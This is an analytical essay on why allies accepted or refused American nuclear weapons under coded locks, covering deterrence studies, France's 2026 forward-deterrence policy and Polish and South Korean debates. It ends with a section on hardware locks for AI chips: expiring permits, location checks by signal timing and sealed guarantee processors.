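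Norway seems to fit Lee's argument, but Lee developed it with Norway in view, so Norway can't serve as an independent test. Much of the argument rests on Norway's terrain and neighbours. Soviet troops would have faced fjords, mountains and Arctic winters in the north, and to come from the south they would first have had to cross northern Germany and Denmark. By that account, Denmark helped shield Norway, but Denmark was not well sheltered itself and still refused the weapons.

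The Norwegian evidence also allows nearly the opposite reading, that Norway felt exposed. It kept allied aircraft and ships away from the area nearest the Soviet border so as not to provoke Moscow. Living next to a major Soviet base could make a country want nuclear weapons for protection, or make it afraid of what the Soviets would do if it had them. Lee believes that Norway's politics reflected its sheltered position, but concedes that the study cannot trace how geography shaped what Norwegians thought. The Labour Party, which dominated Norwegian politics, had strongly anti-nuclear supporters, and the conservative governments of the 1980s left the policy in place.

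Avey (2017), in *The Historical Rarity of Foreign-Deployed Nuclear Weapon Crises*, examined the fear of provocation more generally and found that deploying nuclear weapons abroad has seldom led to crises. This doesn't quite show that Norway's caution was mistaken. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 followed a deployment very close to a rival superpower, and governments may have avoided other deployments that looked equally dangerous.

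An ally's exposure to a nuclear adversary still seems to affect what it wants from its protector. *NATO's Nuclear Types* (Herzog 2026) argues that both this exposure and the ally's military spending shape those preferences. A survey in ten NATO countries during the war in Ukraine found that public preferences differed strongly between countries. Poland, which borders both Russia and Belarus, has repeatedly proposed to host American nuclear weapons, but other allies have shown little enthusiasm. Hosting requires Washington's agreement as well as the ally's, so a country that does not host, such as Poland, has not necessarily refused.

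### Hosts and non-hosts under attack

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared many countries from 1950 to 2000 to find out whether stationing nuclear weapons in an allied country deters attacks. They wanted to know how a nuclear power can convince an enemy that it will defend an ally. It can publicly promise to do so, which makes it harder to back down later, or it can commit resources in advance, for instance by moving nuclear weapons to the ally's territory. Political scientists call the first tying one's hands and the second a sunk cost.

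The two researchers used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000, which they believed were all the publicly known ones. The list includes American, Soviet and British deployments. They then checked whether states that hosted such weapons were attacked less often than other states, and made the same comparison for states with a nuclear-armed ally.

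Alliances with nuclear states did much to deter attacks. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, an article about the study, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) call a nuclear-armed ally one of the best deterrents a country can have, and far better than an ordinary military alliance. They found no detectable added protection from stationing the weapons on the ally's soil. Many hosts were never attacked, but neither were many countries that hosted no weapons, and the difference between the two groups was statistically negligible. They concluded that a promise to defend allies, backed by weapons based elsewhere, would protect them just as well, and that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe was particularly weak.

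If the study's finding is correct, hosting the weapons did not make West Germany safer, and Norway lost no protection by refusing them. But the study could find a negligible difference even if hosting had a modest effect, because attacks are rare and it covers only 23 deployments. NATO's history provides almost no evidence either way, because the Soviet Union never attacked any member, including those without the weapons. The study would also understate the weapons' effect if those in West Germany helped deter an attack on Denmark, because it would count Denmark as safe without weapons.

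### Weapons may go where attack is likeliest

A more serious difficulty is that governments do not place nuclear weapons at random. Suppose there are 80 allies, all with the same promise of protection. Forty are exposed, and eight of these would be attacked over some period if they had no nuclear weapons on their soil. The other forty are sheltered, and two of them would be attacked. The protector puts weapons in all the exposed countries and none of the sheltered ones, and the weapons prevent three quarters of the attacks on their hosts.

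| | Exposed allies, all hosting | Sheltered allies, none hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of allies | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks to expect without the weapons | 8 | 2 |
| Attacks the weapons prevent | 6 | 0 |
| Attacks a researcher would count | 2 | 2 |

The weapons prevented six attacks, but a researcher who compared the two groups would find a 5 percent attack rate in both and might conclude that the weapons were useless. This selection problem arises because the hosts were in more danger to begin with, which masks the effect of the weapons.

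Researchers can solve this by comparing exposed allies that hosted weapons with exposed allies that did not. If only twenty of the exposed allies had weapons, one of those twenty would be attacked, against four of the twenty without weapons, and the effect would be easy to see. But this works only if some exposed allies have no weapons and researchers can tell how much danger each ally was in. They can measure distances and armies fairly well, but it is much harder to measure how likely an attack seemed to officials at the time, which would have determined where the weapons went.

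The companion study, *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser 2014), suggests that the problem is real. It used the same kind of data to examine why countries station nuclear weapons abroad, and found that the main motives were protecting allies and projecting military power. If the motive was protection, the weapons probably went to allies in more than average danger, as in the example, and the deterrence study would understate their effect. If the motive was projecting power, a nuclear state may have put the weapons wherever its aircraft could best reach their targets, even if the host was fairly safe, and the deterrence study could then overstate how well they prevented attacks.

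*Understanding Foreign Deployed Nuclear Weapons*, Sorg's 2023 dissertation, reaches a different result. Sorg assembled new data on American deployments to fourteen host nations, covering each type of aircraft, missile or gun that could deliver the weapons. He found support for the power motive, but not for the idea that the United States placed the weapons where they were needed to deter an attack on the host. He argues instead that it placed them to reassure allies that might otherwise have acted independently of its alliance system, and his data largely support this.

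The disagreement matters for the selection problem because, if Sorg is right, the weapons did not systematically go to the allies in most danger, and the finding that they added little deterrence becomes more believable. The question remains open, though. The two data sets differ, since Sorg leaves out Soviet and British deployments, and the two explanations overlap, since a threatened ally is often the one that most needs reassurance.

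Fuhrmann and Sechser also found that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons played little part in decisions to deploy them. But van Hooft considers American guarantees, including nuclear sharing, crucial in dissuading Cold War allies from building their own bombs. Both could be right, because sharing may have discouraged Germany from building a bomb even if Washington sent the weapons for other reasons.

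None of these statistics directly shows why a host accepted the weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser counted attacks, while their companion study and Sorg's first study explain choices made mainly by the weapons' owner. A government in 1958 had no such figures and had to rely on its own beliefs. West Germany may have accepted the weapons because it thought they would prevent attacks, even if they never did. The statistics are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a state had to host the weapons to be protected than against the claim that it hosted them for protection.

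### Whether citizens feel safer

Governments might also have accepted the weapons to reassure their own people. In the second part of Sorg's dissertation, he and Julian Wucherpfennig tested whether American deployments have this effect. They analysed existing opinion surveys and ran their own experiments. In the experiments, they asked Germans to consider a withdrawal of American forces or nuclear weapons, and Czechs, whose country has no American nuclear weapons, to consider a new deployment. They assigned the scenarios at random, so the people who saw different ones were otherwise alike on average, which avoids the selection problem.

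People saw less need for national defence when American troops or nuclear weapons were present, but they did not necessarily feel better protected. This counts against the usual theory of free-riding, which assumes that citizens neglect their own defence because they feel safe under another country's protection. Some people distrust the protector or doubt that nuclear weapons deter anyone, and they may see a foreign deployment as a danger.

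In *Before Deploying More U.S. Forces to Europe, Consider the Consequences*, Sorg and Wucherpfennig (2022) recall that 1.3 million West Germans demonstrated in 1983 against new American missiles, and that people also protested in the other four countries due to receive them. Washington had ordered the missiles specifically to reassure its allies.

The allied governments went ahead anyway, so calming the public was probably not their main reason for hosting, at least by the 1980s. The surveys are weak evidence about the original decisions, because they asked Germans and Czechs about a hypothetical deployment, while a minister in 1957 had Soviet divisions across the border and access to classified reports. Ministers may well have felt reassured by the weapons even though voters were frightened of them.

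### Why some allies opt in

Bell gives more direct evidence of the hosts' motives, because he used interviews and documents to trace how each of eleven present-day allies decided whether to take part in nuclear sharing. Nine of the eleven fall into two groups on the five factors he compared.

| Factor | Belgium, Germany, Greece, Italy, Netherlands (assumed to take part) | Canada, Denmark, Norway, Portugal (assumed not to) |
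|---|---|---|
| Extra cost, relative to the defence budget | Low | High |
| Domestic opposition | High | High |
| Perceived threat from Russia | Fairly mild | Low to medium |
| Alignment | Strong role in the EU, to offset dependence on the United States | Close ties to the United States |
| Standing in NATO | Highly valued | Secured by other means |

Turkey, which he assumes takes part, and Spain, which he assumes does not, fit neither pattern.

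Allies that take part in NATO's nuclear mission differ from those that stay out mainly in cost, in alignment and in how they seek standing. Both groups have plenty of domestic opposition. Surprisingly, the participants do not see a much greater threat from Russia than the others do, so a stronger wish for protection is unlikely to explain the difference. Allies that stay out also face little political penalty, since Bell finds that NATO effectively exempts the nuclear mission from its usual checks on whether members carry a fair share of the burden.

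Bell checked these patterns with fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. In this method, a researcher scores how far each country fits each factor, from zero to one, then looks for combinations of factors that go with taking part. The method suits small groups of countries, but eleven is too few for it to show much. Even if each of the five factors could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, most of them with no matching country. Cost and alignment also nearly always go together here, so the method can't be used to determine which one matters.

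The officials Bell interviewed may have given reasons that sound better than the real ones. He also studied governments whose predecessors had accepted or refused the weapons decades earlier, and continuing an old arrangement is easier than starting one. West Germany's fear of the Soviet Union in the 1950s was strong, and Bell's results do not rule out that it first accepted the weapons for protection.

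Canada, Denmark, Norway and Portugal could probably do without hosting the bombs because they already had close ties to Washington and other ways to gain standing in NATO.

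## Whether acceptance survives doubt about the protector

If allies accepted American custody mainly in return for protection, the bargain should be weakest when they doubt that protection. In June 1962, according to an account in Hughes's 1963 survey, an American asked Strauss whether West Germany would face overwhelming political pressure to build its own deterrent once France had a full one and if Britain kept hers. Strauss conceded that there would be some pressure, but said it would become overwhelming only if the United States seemed to be disengaging from Europe or its guarantees there weakened materially. He saw no sign of either.

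The account comes from an unevaluated intelligence report and may not give Strauss's exact words. He also had a motive for the warning, because he used the same conversation to ask for a NATO or European nuclear force. Still, the prediction is fairly specific. He didn't expect a French bomb alone to push Germany into building its own, though some American officials feared it would.

An ally that doubts the United States would defend it can ask for more American weapons on its soil, look for a second protector, or, most drastically, build its own bomb. If allies did none of these things even when they seriously doubted the Americans, protection was probably not their main reason for accepting US-locked weapons.

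An ally might also send the weapons away. In *Nervous Allies and Trump*, the political scientist Richard Betts (2025) distinguishes an ally's fear that its protector will not defend it (abandonment) from its fear that the protector will drag it into an unnecessary nuclear war (entrapment). Normally one fear falls as the other rises. Betts thinks President Donald Trump can increase both, because he threatens to withhold protection from allies and behaves aggressively toward adversaries.

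### American reliability since 2025

The Trump administration has weakened European confidence in both the NATO treaty and American troops, although the United States has not left NATO and its bombs are still in Europe. *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Trump has led an effort to reduce American conventional involvement in Europe's defence. He has also struck energy deals with President Vladimir Putin and increased pressure on Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. On 3 December 2026 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, spoke openly of uncertainty from the American side, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Danmark underskriver aftale med Frankrig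 om atomafskrækkelse* (2026).

Strauss's milder condition, a material weakening of the guarantee, has therefore arguably been met, but an actual American departure has not happened. However, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made Europeans more afraid of Russia before Trump returned to office. An ally that seeks more nuclear protection in 2026 may be reacting to Moscow, to Washington or to both, and we can't tell which from its choice alone.

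### Macron's "forward deterrence"

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. According to *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, the policy lets allies take part in French nuclear exercises. French strategic aircraft can also fly over selected allied countries and deploy there temporarily, but France does not plan to station nuclear weapons in those countries.

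Macron also announced more warheads, the first increase since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, and said France would stop disclosing the size of its arsenal. His policy rests on an older official view that events outside France can affect its vital interests, which Ifri (2026), a French research institute, traces to a 1972 defence White Paper. After the Cold War, successive French governments tried to discuss this idea with European partners, often with little success.

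This time the partners accepted. Eight countries had joined by the speech, and Norway followed in May and Finland in September, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Współpraca w kwestii odstraszania nuklearnego* (2026). The table compares these countries with the six the Associated Press lists as hosts of American nuclear weapons. Britain is on that list again because American bombs have reportedly returned to an air base there.

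| State | American nuclear weapons on its soil | Joined forward deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Belgium, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Yes | March 2026 |
| Italy, Turkey | Yes | No |
| Greece | Until 2001 | March 2026 |
| Denmark | Only in Greenland, during the Cold War | March 2026 |
| Poland, Sweden | No | March 2026 |
| Norway | No | May 2026 |
| Finland | No | September 2026 |

Four of the six hosts have added France as a second protector, as one would expect if they valued protection and had begun to doubt the United States. But Denmark and Norway, which refused American warheads for decades, have done the same, so hosts are not the only countries that want French protection.

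Joining also requires little of a government, so it is weak evidence of how worried that government is. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said it would be useful to get information and be involved in a process that might take 10 to 15 years, but he ruled out nuclear weapons on Finnish soil in peacetime. Frederiksen emphasised joint exercises from early 2027 and better access to intelligence. The joint statement she signed with Macron, Statsministeriet's *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*, places the cooperation within Denmark's existing nuclear weapons policy, so Denmark can take part and still refuse to host the weapons.

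Germany has gone furthest. In July 2026 a French Rafale fighter was at Nörvenich air base, near Cologne, for a meeting of the two countries' defence and security council. Macron said it was the first time Germany had temporarily hosted a French aircraft able to carry nuclear missiles, though it did not necessarily have one on board, according to Höller (2026), in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*. The day before, French Rafales had refuelled in the air alongside German Eurofighters. Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise, which Politico identified as "Poker", planned for September.

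### Protection without a share in control

Only France decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, though Germany and other partners may take on conventional tasks. Macron promised to develop the policy "in full respect of our sovereignty", according to Adnkronos' *Macron, 'now advanced nuclear deterrence'* (2026).

France's partners get a smaller role than the hosts of American weapons. German, Belgian, Dutch and Italian pilots train to deliver American bombs, so their governments can at least withhold the aircraft. Under the French policy, French crews fly French aircraft from allied airfields, and the host supplies only support. In *Macron's Nuclear Gamble*, Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz (2026) call this forward presence rather than nuclear sharing, and worry that allies used to working closely with the Americans will find it less reassuring. One European minister told the Wall Street Journal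 that the French would let partners participate "as much as the Americans". That is about right for the decision to use the weapons, but it overstates the partners' role in delivering them.

France is therefore offering others much the kind of dependence it once refused, when de Gaulle doubted that any state would risk its own cities to defend another state. Macron and his adviser Chatel argue that France and its neighbours share a fate in a way that Europe and America do not. Chatel told a conference in Warsaw that France shared "the same geography" with its partners and was economically and socially continuous with them. Macron asked whether anything could threaten the survival of France's closest partners without affecting French vital interests.

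This argument is reasonable for Belgium and Germany, because an army that conquered them would be at the French border. It is weaker for Finland, whose capital is about 1,900 kilometres from Paris. Macron also phrased his point as a question, which leaves a French president free to answer it differently in a crisis. Still, the charge of hypocrisy is somewhat unfair. De Gaulle objected to foreign-controlled weapons on French soil, and Macron is not asking any partner to store French weapons permanently. Partners also remain under the American guarantee, so they need not rely on France alone.

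French politics are a more immediate problem. The presidential election is due in spring 2027, and Marine Le Pen's far-right party, the Rassemblement National, led the polls in October 2026. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz describe the party as hostile to European nuclear commitments. They want France and its partners to secure the policy before the vote with regular ministerial consultations, joint exercises and treaty commitments. The Wall Street Journal reported that France kept complete control partly to make the plan acceptable to Le Pen's party. If so, the terms that give partners so little influence may also help the policy survive a change of president. But a partner that doubts Washington because American presidents change their minds has the same reason to be careful about Paris.

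### Who wants a part in American sharing

Doubt about the Americans has not reduced allies' interest in American nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Washington was open to deploying parts of its nuclear arsenal in more European countries. It also reported that Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were interested in hosting bases for dual-capable aircraft, which can carry conventional or nuclear bombs. The Polish deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, and the Lithuanian defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, confirmed that talks were taking place, though Kaunas said the details were classified.

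Poland wants a role in nuclear sharing without hosting warheads. Former president Andrzej Duda had welcomed the idea of hosting them, but Donald Tusk's government has been more cautious. In August Zalewski said at NATO headquarters that Poland "does not want to have nuclear warheads on its territory" (Popilnichenko, *Poland Rejects Hosting Allied Nuclear Warheads on Its Territory*, 2026). His remarks caused a political storm at home (Kubik, *Bitwa o broń jądrową dla Polski*, 2026). In October the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said Poland planned to join American nuclear sharing and develop its dialogue with France (Kommersant, *В Польше заявили о намерении участвовать в ядерных программах США и Франции*, 2026).

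The two ministers need not contradict each other, because an ally can join the nuclear mission without storing bombs. Artur Kacprzyk, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, described to the Associated Press a "nuclear sharing light" in which Polish aircraft would be certified to carry American bombs, but the bombs would stay further west. The Polish aircraft could then replace German or Dutch ones that an enemy had destroyed. Kacprzyk also said Washington had repeatedly indicated that putting the weapons in eastern member states would provoke Russia too much. Zalewski may therefore have been refusing something Poland was unlikely to get.

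Alberque, who wrote a history of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty came to permit nuclear sharing, also thinks new storage sites are unlikely. According to his *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* (2026), a new host would need the same two agreements as the Cold War hosts, one of which has to go to Congress. Certifying an ally's aircraft for the nuclear mission would need at most an arrangement between the two air forces. He lists eight allies without American bombs that have ordered or expect to order F-35A fighters, 355 to 391 in all. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain together expect 213. If every ally certified its aircraft, the number available for the mission would nearly triple.

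Another argument for spreading the mission is military. Alberque estimates that Russia could destroy all the American bombs in Europe and the aircraft meant to carry them by striking seven air bases. More certified aircraft and more airfields would make such a strike much harder, even if the bombs stayed in the same countries until a crisis.

This only partly supports the prediction that doubt makes allies want more weapons on their soil. Poland and Lithuania want closer involvement, but Poland has publicly refused the warheads. Neither has publicly asked for custody of American bombs or a share in the decision to use them. Polish interest in sharing also dates from Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when fear of Russia was a more obvious motive than doubt about America. A NATO official told the Associated Press that the alliance had been reviewing its nuclear posture for several years, and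 that the review was unrelated to American decisions about conventional forces.

Kacprzyk doubted that nuclear cooperation could make up for the withdrawal of American soldiers. He argued that a protector sends contradictory signals if it says it might risk nuclear war for an ally but will not send troops to fight there. The Polish government seems to agree that troops matter, since it was negotiating over permanent American bases at the same time.

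### Whether French and American protection compete

Governments that have joined the French policy insist that it complements American protection. Merz said in July that Germany would continue to uphold NATO's nuclear sharing. On 2 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed a statement in which they called their cooperation complementary to NATO's nuclear mission and mentioned the Dutch aircraft that contribute to it. Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas annoncent le renforcement de leur coopération* (2026) reports that they named American extended deterrence among the foundations of European security. The Netherlands is thus cooperating with France while it continues to host American weapons.

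These statements are partly diplomacy, because no host wants to give Trump an excuse to leave. Two recent papers offer better evidence that the guarantees support each other. Névine Schepers writes in the Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that French officials carefully coordinated the complementary approach with the Americans before Macron's speech, knowing that many allies would be reluctant to cooperate openly without American support. Marcuz likewise argues in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO* (2026) that France wants to complement American deterrence, not replace it.

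The opposing view is that two protectors can interfere with each other. *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (Stokes, 2026) warns that unless Paris coordinates carefully, it could fragment the signals sent to an adversary, cause friction over bases, and make allies anxious about the American guarantee. France negotiates with each partner separately, and defence officials told the Wall Street Journal that the partners constantly compare what the French have told them. A Russian planner might conclude that nobody knows exactly what France has promised. That uncertainty might deter an attack, but it could also tempt Russia to test a weakly protected ally.

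Competition could also benefit the allies. Alberque suspects that jealousy of France's success in making nuclear agreements across Europe drove some of the American interest in wider sharing. This is plausible, because a protector that wants to keep its influence has a reason to improve its offer when another country makes a rival one. Allies had little of this bargaining power in the 1950s, when no European country could offer them much nuclear protection.

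For now, the case for complementarity is stronger, mainly because no host has had to choose between American and French protection. The risk would come if the United States left. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz describe the French policy as insurance that lets Europeans prepare a fallback without openly challenging Washington. But Schepers finds that it provides no concrete alternative if American deterrence in NATO weakens severely or collapses, which is the event allies fear most.

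### Why doubt has not produced new national forces

Betts considers sharing a compromise for an ally that fears dependence but also fears the consequences of escaping it. Escape would have been expensive and dangerous for West Germany, and an ally that tried it now would also face international sanctions for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Writing in early 2025, Betts saw no groundswell in Europe for new national forces and no significant interest in Germany. He suggested that if the Americans retreated, Britain and France might take over the sharing. The host countries' moves toward France in 2026 fit that suggestion, although France has kept more control for itself than "sharing" implies.

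He thinks the compromise is largely symbolic. He distinguishes positive control, the assurance that one can fire a weapon, from negative control, the power to stop someone else from firing it. Coded locks give the United States negative control over the weapons assigned to allies, so an ally cannot use them if Washington breaks its promise. The ally also cannot prevent Washington from escalating with other weapons.

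Betts thinks some allies had a little positive control around 1960. In 1959 a visiting congressman found a British officer holding both keys to a Thor missile, and the Pentagon was indifferent when it found out. But Betts sees no sign that such loose custody eased European strategists' doubts about America. Few people outside the military knew about it, so it can't show whether real control would have reassured governments that knew they had it.

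Betts is probably right about what a locked bomb can do in a war, but he may underrate its value before one. As long as American bombs stay in Germany, they are some evidence that the United States has not left. This may be why host countries keep them even though they trust the president less.

South Korea provides a closer test of Strauss's prediction than Europe does. In 1971 President Richard Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions there, and that same year President Park Chung-hee secretly started a long-term nuclear programme. The Ford administration later stopped the weapons research by applying pressure and, as a concession, dropping a plan to abolish a joint military organisation. President Jimmy Carter then announced that he would withdraw the remaining division, but changed course after much controversy in Washington.

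American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea throughout this period, but they did not stop Park from seeking his own. He reacted to the departure of American soldiers much as Strauss had said Germany would. The South Korean government gave up its weapons research once Washington insisted on it and renewed its commitment. This suggests that an ally judges its protector more by its troops than by its stored warheads, though one case does not prove it.

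Doubt about American protection is growing again in Seoul. Betts cites surveys in which up to 76 percent of South Koreans wanted a national bomb. Two thirds of the country's elite were opposed or unsure, but at least half of those said they would change their minds if the United States abandoned South Korea. In one survey of the elite, the least popular nuclear option was the return of American weapons under American control alone. Many preferred dual control, but if that meant either side could veto the weapons' use, it would not help an abandoned ally.

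German and Dutch leaders can turn to France when they doubt the Americans, and don't have to decide yet whether they want their own bomb. South Korea has no nuclear-armed ally besides the United States. Betts therefore thinks that if that alliance collapsed completely, South Korea would logically build its own nuclear weapons.

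## How an external lock on an AI chip would work and who would hold the key

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run AI models. Their owners can normally use them as they like. A PAL, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, responds only to a code, but a chip lock could restrict or stop a chip if its permit expired, if it was in a forbidden location or if it was used for a forbidden computation. Most of this technology is still at the design stage, but location checks have begun to spread.

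### Smuggled chips and unverifiable promises

Officials are interested in chip locks mainly because of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) finds that restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China through routes including university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

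The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the export rules, has a small budget for the task, and smugglers can fool its inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men linked to the server company Super Micro. They allegedly shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas bearing the makers' labels and serial-number stickers. Smuggling would be harder to hide with labeled replicas if the chips reported their own location or stopped working in the wrong country.

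Some researchers have a more ambitious aim, which is to verify international agreements on AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors reading its code. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments could check such an agreement, and expect well-resourced states to try to cheat. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that could act as a neutral third party, confirming that a state had complied while revealing little else.

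Avellar and Grunewald hope that export enforcement will provide practice for such agreements. The technology overlaps, but the two purposes need different kinds of trust. An exporting government suspects only the foreign user, so it needs to trust only its own lock. In an agreement between rivals, all the parties suspect one another, and each has to trust a lock that the others can also use against it.

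### Permits that expire

Licensing is the simplest chip lock. A scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The maker gives each chip a unique identity and stores the permit issuer's public key in it. With this key the chip can recognise the issuer's signature but cannot forge it.
2. The owner applies for a permit for that chip.
3. The issuer writes a permit that names the chip, an expiry date and any limits on use, and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret.
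4. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the date, and runs if all three are in order.
5. When the permit expires, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one.

The issuer can cut off a chip by not renewing its permit. It doesn't have to find the chip or send it a signal, so this also works on a smuggled chip that never connects to the internet. But the chip keeps running until its current permit expires. With three-month permits, a government cutting off a country's chips on a random day would wait about six weeks for the average chip to stop, and up to three months for the last one. Shorter permits would make the threat more immediate, but every owner would depend more on the issuer's office staying open.

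Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a permit only for chip computations with certain properties, such as training runs above a set size, so that most users would never need to apply for one.

Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could write valid permits for every chip in the scheme. An owner could also try to set the chip's clock back, so the chip needs either a clock the owner can't adjust or a counter that tracks how much work it has done. A permit identifies the chip but not its user, so a front company could obtain a permit legitimately and then rent the chip to someone else.

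Some of the parts exist. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), NVIDIA's data-centre chips with confidential computing, a hardware protection for data in use, have a built-in identity and can sign reports about their own firmware. It is much harder to enforce a permit's expiry against an owner who has a laboratory and plenty of time. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their own hardware, which could also enforce permits, may have to compromise on security. A scheme that deters ordinary companies will probably be feasible well before one that can withstand a determined state.

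### Timing a chip's replies

Location checking relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than

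distance ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Say the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip isn't there on either calculation.

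If the reply had taken 15 milliseconds, the verifier could rule out Hainan only by assuming the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, which would put the chip within 1,500 kilometres. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 2,250 kilometres. Most internet traffic goes through fibre, but radio signals in air travel at nearly the vacuum speed, so a smuggler with a good enough radio link could have the chip reply in time from beyond 1,500 kilometres. A cautious verifier would use the vacuum figure or place a server closer to the chip.

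The true distance is usually well below the limit, since cables don't run straight and equipment adds delay. If the chip in the first example took 2 milliseconds to sign its reply, the signal travelled for only 8 milliseconds, and the fibre limit was 800 kilometres. Ignoring such delays makes the circle too large, but the chip is still inside it, so a verifier can safely rule out a forbidden country that lies outside the circle.

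An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A quick reply to a server in Singapore therefore shows that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might come from China or from a badly connected building in Malaysia. So a scheme has to make owners show where their chips are, and treat prolonged slowness or silence as grounds for an inspection.

With enough servers, the circles overlap in a fairly small area. In one test on a rented chip in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay had usable timings from only 30 reference points, and those timings alone could not rule out Reykjavik. For an NVIDIA B200 chip, they used 168 probes around the world and placed it within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre. The round trip to the nearest probe took 0.79 milliseconds, so by the fibre formula the chip was at most 79 kilometres from that probe.

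The most serious weakness is the chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location by having a cheap computer in Singapore reply for a chip in China. Alpay and Alpay suggest tying each reply to tiny timing differences inside the particular chip, which would be hard to fake, but they do not claim this makes the check tamper-proof. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective, but note that the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

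A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is correct, and it will matter more if smugglers turn to renting chips abroad. The article's claim that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale looks less convincing now. NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that its location tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the tool. The tool uses server data as well as communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

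Location checking is thus much closer to routine use than the other two mechanisms. The CSET researchers compared several methods, including inspections by video and by mail, and found that only physical inspections and timed replies were secure and accurate enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one, timed replies detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

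Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the signed replies work only on NVIDIA's two newest chip generations, that CSET estimates timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, and that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement takes effect. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster said NVIDIA's own representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

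Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have been diverted. Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose the method, and that periodic on-site audits could be enough.

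Timing checks alone don't lock a chip. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says they contain no kill switch and don't reveal what a chip is computing. To turn the check into a lock, the maker would have to add what *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls "region locking". A chip that could not prove its location would shut down or communicate more slowly with other chips. Accuracy would then matter far more, because a broken cable could stop a law-abiding data centre instead of just prompting a phone call.

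### A sealed processor with rules that can change

Petrie and colleagues call their proposal a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It could include both of the other mechanisms, along with rules that nobody has thought of yet:

1. The maker seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor.
2. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip goes through the guarantee processor, which can examine, encrypt and sign it.
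3. During a large training run, the guarantee processors on thousands of chips exchange signed messages and add up the computation. They can then certify that the total stayed below a limit without revealing the total itself.
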